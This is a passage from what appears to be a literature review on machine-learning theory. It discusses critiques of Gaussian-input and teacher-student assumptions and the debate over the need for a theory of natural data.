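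Other work also questions Gaussian inputs. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) reports that networks learn differently on MNIST than on independent teacher-student data. *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (2020) describes the standard model as easy to analyse but unrealistic, and replaces the single nonlinear function with a deep network that can generate realistic images. Liu also calls Gaussian inputs unrealistic, but thinks it is hard to find an assumption that is both realistic and tractable. Liu's algorithm avoids the problem by choosing its own inputs, which is possible when studying an existing model but not when learning from a fixed dataset.

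The two sides agree more than this suggests. Goldt and colleagues keep the teacher network and change only where the inputs come from. Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among the main open problems. They answer the objection that the field needs a theory of data instead of a theory of learning by saying it needs both.
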